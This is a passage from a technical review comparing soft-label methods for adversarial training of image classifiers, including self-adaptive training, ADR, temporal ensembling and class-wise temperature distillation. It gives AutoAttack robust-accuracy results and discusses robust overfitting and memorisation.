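$$t\leftarrow 0.9\,t+0.1\,p,$$

and trains on it with cross-entropy. Images with a less certain target also count for less in the loss, in proportion to the target's largest probability. If the network keeps predicting 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the target after ten updates is about 0.74 cat, 0.20 dog and 0.07 ship.

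When training starts using the model's labels matters because the model's early predictions are poor. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reuses self-adaptive labels in one-step training against attacks that change only a few pixels. Starting them at epoch 50 gave better results than starting at epoch 30 or 70.

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR) takes its labels from a moving average of the network's weights instead of its predictions. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, found that robust networks are less confident when they are wrong, and that their predictions change little under attack. They therefore use the averaged network's prediction on the clean image as a guide for the perturbed one. After softening this prediction with a temperature to get $r$, they mix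 it with the one-hot label:

$$q=\omega_i\,r+(1-\omega_i)\,e_y,\qquad \omega_i=\omega-\big(\max_k r_k-r_y\big),$$

with $\omega_i$ clipped to lie between 0 and 1. During training on CIFAR-10, $\omega$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2, so the label relies more on the averaged network as that network improves.

At $\omega=0.9$, the example prediction gives a label of 0.64 cat, 0.27 dog and 0.09 ship. If the averaged network wrongly predicts 0.3 cat, 0.6 dog and 0.1 ship, $\omega_i$ falls to 0.6 and the label becomes 0.58 cat, 0.36 dog and 0.06 ship. This correction always leaves the true class with the highest probability. Self-adaptive training does not guarantee this. If a network kept predicting 0.2 cat, 0.7 dog and 0.1 ship, "dog" would overtake "cat" in the target after 11 updates.

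Huang and colleagues designed the method for data sets with wrong labels. When they randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels in ordinary training, the targets recovered the correct class for 94.6% of the images. In adversarial training, however, the original labels are mostly right and the network is often wrong about hard images.

### Robust accuracy under AutoAttack

The first five rows below come from *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* and the last two from Wu and colleagues. All seven networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD.

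| Labels | Best robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Final robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Uniform smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| One-hot (Wu and colleagues) | 48.81% | 43.19% |
| ADR | 50.38% | 47.18% |

Self-adaptive training, distillation and temporal ensembling perform about equally well, differing by less than 0.4 points at either checkpoint. All three nearly stop the decline, while uniform smoothing still loses 4.6 points. Stronger uniform smoothing probably wouldn't close the gap at the best checkpoint, because Pang and colleagues tried true-class weights down to about 0.6 on the same architecture and never gained more than 0.7 points over one-hot labels.

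ADR declines by 3.2 points, more than the other model-made labels, possibly because its labels come from more recent predictions. Its averaged network mainly reflects the last 200 or so weight updates, about half an epoch, so it may start to overfit soon after the network in training does. Temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training average predictions over roughly ten epochs, and the teachers in distillation don't change at all.

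Temporal ensembling also helped on other data sets. On SVHN, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.44% to 50.61% with temporal ensembling and from 46.61% to 38.24% with one-hot labels. Combining temporal ensembling with TRADES raised the best SVHN result by 11 points, from 40.36% to 51.45%, but only because the TRADES baseline was weak against AutoAttack. Under 1,000 steps of the CW attack, that baseline had 52.76% accuracy and the gain was 1.2 points.

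These results do not show that it helps to rank one wrong class above another, such as "dog" above "ship". Unlike uniform labels, model-made labels vary the true-class weight from image to image and divide the remaining weight unevenly among the other classes. Difficulty-proportional smoothing varies only the true-class weight, yet it did slightly better than self-adaptive training, temporal ensembling and distillation in Lee and colleagues' tests under A3. Adjusting the true-class weight for each image may therefore matter more than giving similar classes a larger share of the remainder.

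These gains are also possible without soft labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* also tests co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other and keep the original labels. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.60% at its best and 48.49% at the end of training, both higher than with uniform smoothing.

### Labels or weight averaging?

Weight averaging improves robustness by itself, so when a method combines it with new labels, the labels may account for little of the improvement. Wu and colleagues tested the two separately and together. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint.

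| Data set and network | Neither | Weight averaging only | ADR labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.38% | 50.85% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.12% | 53.97% | 53.25% | 54.10% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.95% | 26.27% | 26.87% | 27.51% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 28.45% | 30.22% | 29.35% | 30.46% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 19.30% | 19.46% | 20.23% |
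| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-34-10 | 20.76% | 22.77% | 21.85% | 23.01% |

On the small network, the labels add 1.4 to 1.9 points by themselves and 0.9 to 1.2 on top of weight averaging. On the large network, they add about a point by themselves but only 0.1 to 0.2 on top of weight averaging, which could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues did not retune the label settings for the large network, so better settings might help.

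The two gains overlap partly because ADR's labels come from the weight-averaged network. The network tested in the "labels only" column has ordinary weights, but it was trained on these labels, which can pass on some of the benefit of averaging.

The labels also helped less when Wu and colleagues added adversarial weight perturbation. With both weight averaging and weight perturbation, ADR labels added 0.1 to 1.1 points. When the same combination was used with TRADES on CIFAR-10, the labels lowered robust accuracy from 51.25% to 50.59%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty in TRADES already acts as a soft target.

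Their comparison with other distillation methods on CIFAR-100 needs the same care, because the 28.50% they report for ADR under AutoAttack includes weight averaging and weight perturbation. The four methods that use a teacher reached 25.65% to 26.70%. With the labels alone, ADR reached 26.87%, only 0.17 points more than the best of the four.

Chen and colleagues' result also comes from combining distillation with weight averaging. Temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training reached almost the same accuracy without weight averaging, so model-made labels can produce gains of this size by themselves.

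### Can a network memorise random labels under attack?

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Yinpeng Dong's group argue that robust overfitting comes from memorising one-hot labels. This would require a network to be able to memorise labels under attack. To test whether it can, they gave the CIFAR-10 training images completely random labels and trained a WRN-28-10 against 10-step PGD at 8/255. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

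The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the perturbed training images with TRADES but failed to fit the labels at all with plain PGD training, even though the two methods behave similarly on correct labels. Changing the architecture, optimiser, number of attack steps or budget did not help. Common regularisers such as dropout, weight decay and data augmentation did not stop TRADES from memorising the labels.

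The difference seems to lie in the gradients that update the weights. Let $J$ be the loss under the worst attack and $L$ the loss on the clean image. For two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, Theorem 1 states that

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\le\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\varepsilon K,$$

where $K$ limits how fast the gradient of $L$ changes as the image changes. Even if the two settings are almost identical, the attack may choose a different perturbation for each, so the gradient can jump by up to $2\varepsilon K$. This is only an upper bound, but the measured gradients of PGD training did change abruptly. TRADES avoids much of this instability because its loss includes a term for clean images. During the first 25 epochs, the network began to memorise the clean images while its robust accuracy did not yet rise.

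The group confirmed this explanation by starting PGD training with the loss on clean images and gradually replacing it with the loss on perturbed ones. The network then memorised the random labels, so the original failure came from optimisation rather than a lack of capacity.

This experiment shows that a large network can fit meaningless one-hot labels under attack, but not that such memorisation causes robust overfitting on correct labels. If the ability to memorise random labels determined how much a method overfits, TRADES should overfit more than PGD training. But in Wu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.9 points with TRADES and by 5.6 with PGD training. With correct labels, a network first learns patterns that many images share and may need to memorise only the hard images, which is much easier than memorising all 50,000.

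The group also found that ranking the training images by loss gave nearly the same order for two networks with different random starting points (rank correlation 0.85). This agrees with the other findings on hard examples, but it doesn't show whether a network memorises the label, non-robust features or both.

### When a more robust teacher does harm

A teacher can pass on its own overfitting. Lee and Chung trained networks on labels from an earlier network with the same architecture. Labels from its best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting, while labels from the end of its training worsened it. Choosing a more robust teacher doesn't reliably prevent this, because some strong teachers also caused severe overfitting in their students.

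Lee and Chung trace this to images that the student cannot learn robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, with ten random starting points for each of two forms of adversarial training and for distillation from each of four teachers. They then counted the training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust checkpoints.

| Student architecture | Training images that all 60 networks misclassified |
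|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 |

A large teacher can therefore learn thousands of images that a small student can't. Suppose the teacher recognises an unusual cat from a robust feature that the student cannot represent, and gives the label 0.98 cat. This label is almost as hard for the student to match as a one-hot label, and the student can match it only by memorising details of the image. A less capable teacher might give 0.4 cat, 0.35 dog and 0.25 ship, which requires much less memorisation. In Lee and Chung's experiments, the teacher's uncertainty on these images strongly indicated how robust the student became.

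*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that a student had higher adversarial variance when its teacher was very confident about images perturbed to fool the student. Adversarial variance roughly measures how much a model's predictions under attack depend on the particular training sample. Higher variance was associated with robust overfitting. The teachers in earlier distillation studies were probably uncertain enough to avoid the problem, which may be why it got little attention in those studies.

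A model's labels could also pass on non-robust features, as they did in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, so the standard teacher in Chen and colleagues' method is a possible risk. Wu and colleagues also doubt that robust networks should imitate standard ones on clean images, because robust networks are naturally less confident on them. In the comparison on CIFAR-10, however, Chen and colleagues' method had high robust accuracy and the highest clean accuracy, 84.84% at the best checkpoint. If its standard teacher passed on non-robust features, the harm did not cancel the method's benefits.

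### Different softness for different classes

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. A ResNet-18 that Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with one-hot labels had an average accuracy of 46.44% under AutoAttack, but only 16.80% on its worst class. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, they try to narrow this gap by giving the hard classes sharper labels.

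The first experiment used label smoothing alone. With a true-class weight of 0.8 for every class, accuracy under PGD on the two hardest classes was 24.2% and 30.9%. With weights of 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones, those accuracies rose to 30.2% and 39.1%, while the average changed only from 52.12% to 52.36%.

The full method, anti-bias soft label distillation, takes its labels from a fixed, adversarially trained teacher and gives each class $k$ its own temperature $\tau_k$. After every epoch, the trainer measures the student's loss $R_k$ on each class and updates the temperature:

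$$\tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-\eta\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average loss over all classes and $\eta$ is a step size that starts at 0.1. A class with an above-average loss gets a lower temperature, which makes its labels sharper. If the teacher predicts 0.6 cat, 0.3 dog and 0.1 ship at a temperature of 1, the label is about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. The method keeps separate temperatures for clean and perturbed images, and the student trains on both.

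The next table compares it with one-hot labels and with the distillation method it extends, which does not adjust temperatures by class. For CIFAR-100, the last column covers the worst tenth of the classes.

| Data set and student | Labels | Average robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Worst-class robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One-hot | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Distillation | 51.25% | 25.50% |
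| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Anti-bias distillation | 50.25% | 31.00% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | One-hot | 44.38% | 18.50% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | Distillation | 50.67% | 23.90% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | Anti-bias distillation | 48.71% | 30.30% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | One-hot | 21.78% | 2.30% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Distillation | 26.46% | 3.70% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Anti-bias distillation | 25.39% | 5.60% |

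On CIFAR-10, class-wise temperatures raise accuracy on the worst class by 5.5 to 6.4 points over ordinary distillation and lower average accuracy by 1 to 2 points. A test with PGD alone would not have shown this drop for the ResNet-18, whose average accuracy under PGD rose from 54.00% to 54.50%. On the same network, ordinary distillation had already raised accuracy on the worst class by 8.7 points over one-hot labels, more than the class-wise temperatures then added.

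Among the other methods designed for fairness between classes, the best worst-class result on the ResNet-18 was 29.50%, only 1.5 points below anti-bias distillation. Each CIFAR-10 class has just 1,000 test images, so a gap this small leaves the ranking on the worst class uncertain. But that method averaged 45.97%, more than 4 points below anti-bias distillation.

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. According to Theorem 1, sharper labels for hard classes and softer ones for easy classes narrow the gap in "error risk", but Zhao and colleagues define this risk as cross-entropy with the one-hot label, not as the share of errors. A network that classifies every image correctly still has a cross-entropy of 0.43 if its outputs exactly match labels with a true-class weight of 0.65, compared with 0.05 for a weight of 0.95. Softening the labels of easy classes can therefore narrow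 the gap without making any hard class more robust.

### Extra computation and extra data

Distillation takes the most computation of these methods if no suitable teacher exists, because someone has to train one first. Temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training only need to store a list of probabilities for each image. This takes about 2 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and, according to Huang and colleagues, about 4.5 gigabytes for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes. ADR needs one extra prediction per image, which lengthened an epoch on a ResNet-18 from 81 to 83 seconds. It also needs tuning, since the best temperature and mixing weight differ between data sets.

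Model-made labels may help less when there is more training data. Their clearest advantage over uniform smoothing is in preventing the late decline, and Wang, Pang and colleagues found that 500,000 or more generated images nearly removed that decline with mild uniform smoothing. Wu and colleagues combined ADR with a million generated images on CIFAR-100, and a PreActResNet-18 reached 29.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 28.50% for an earlier recipe that used generated images. But this compares whole training recipes, and Wu and colleagues report no run that used the same images with one-hot or uniformly smoothed labels.
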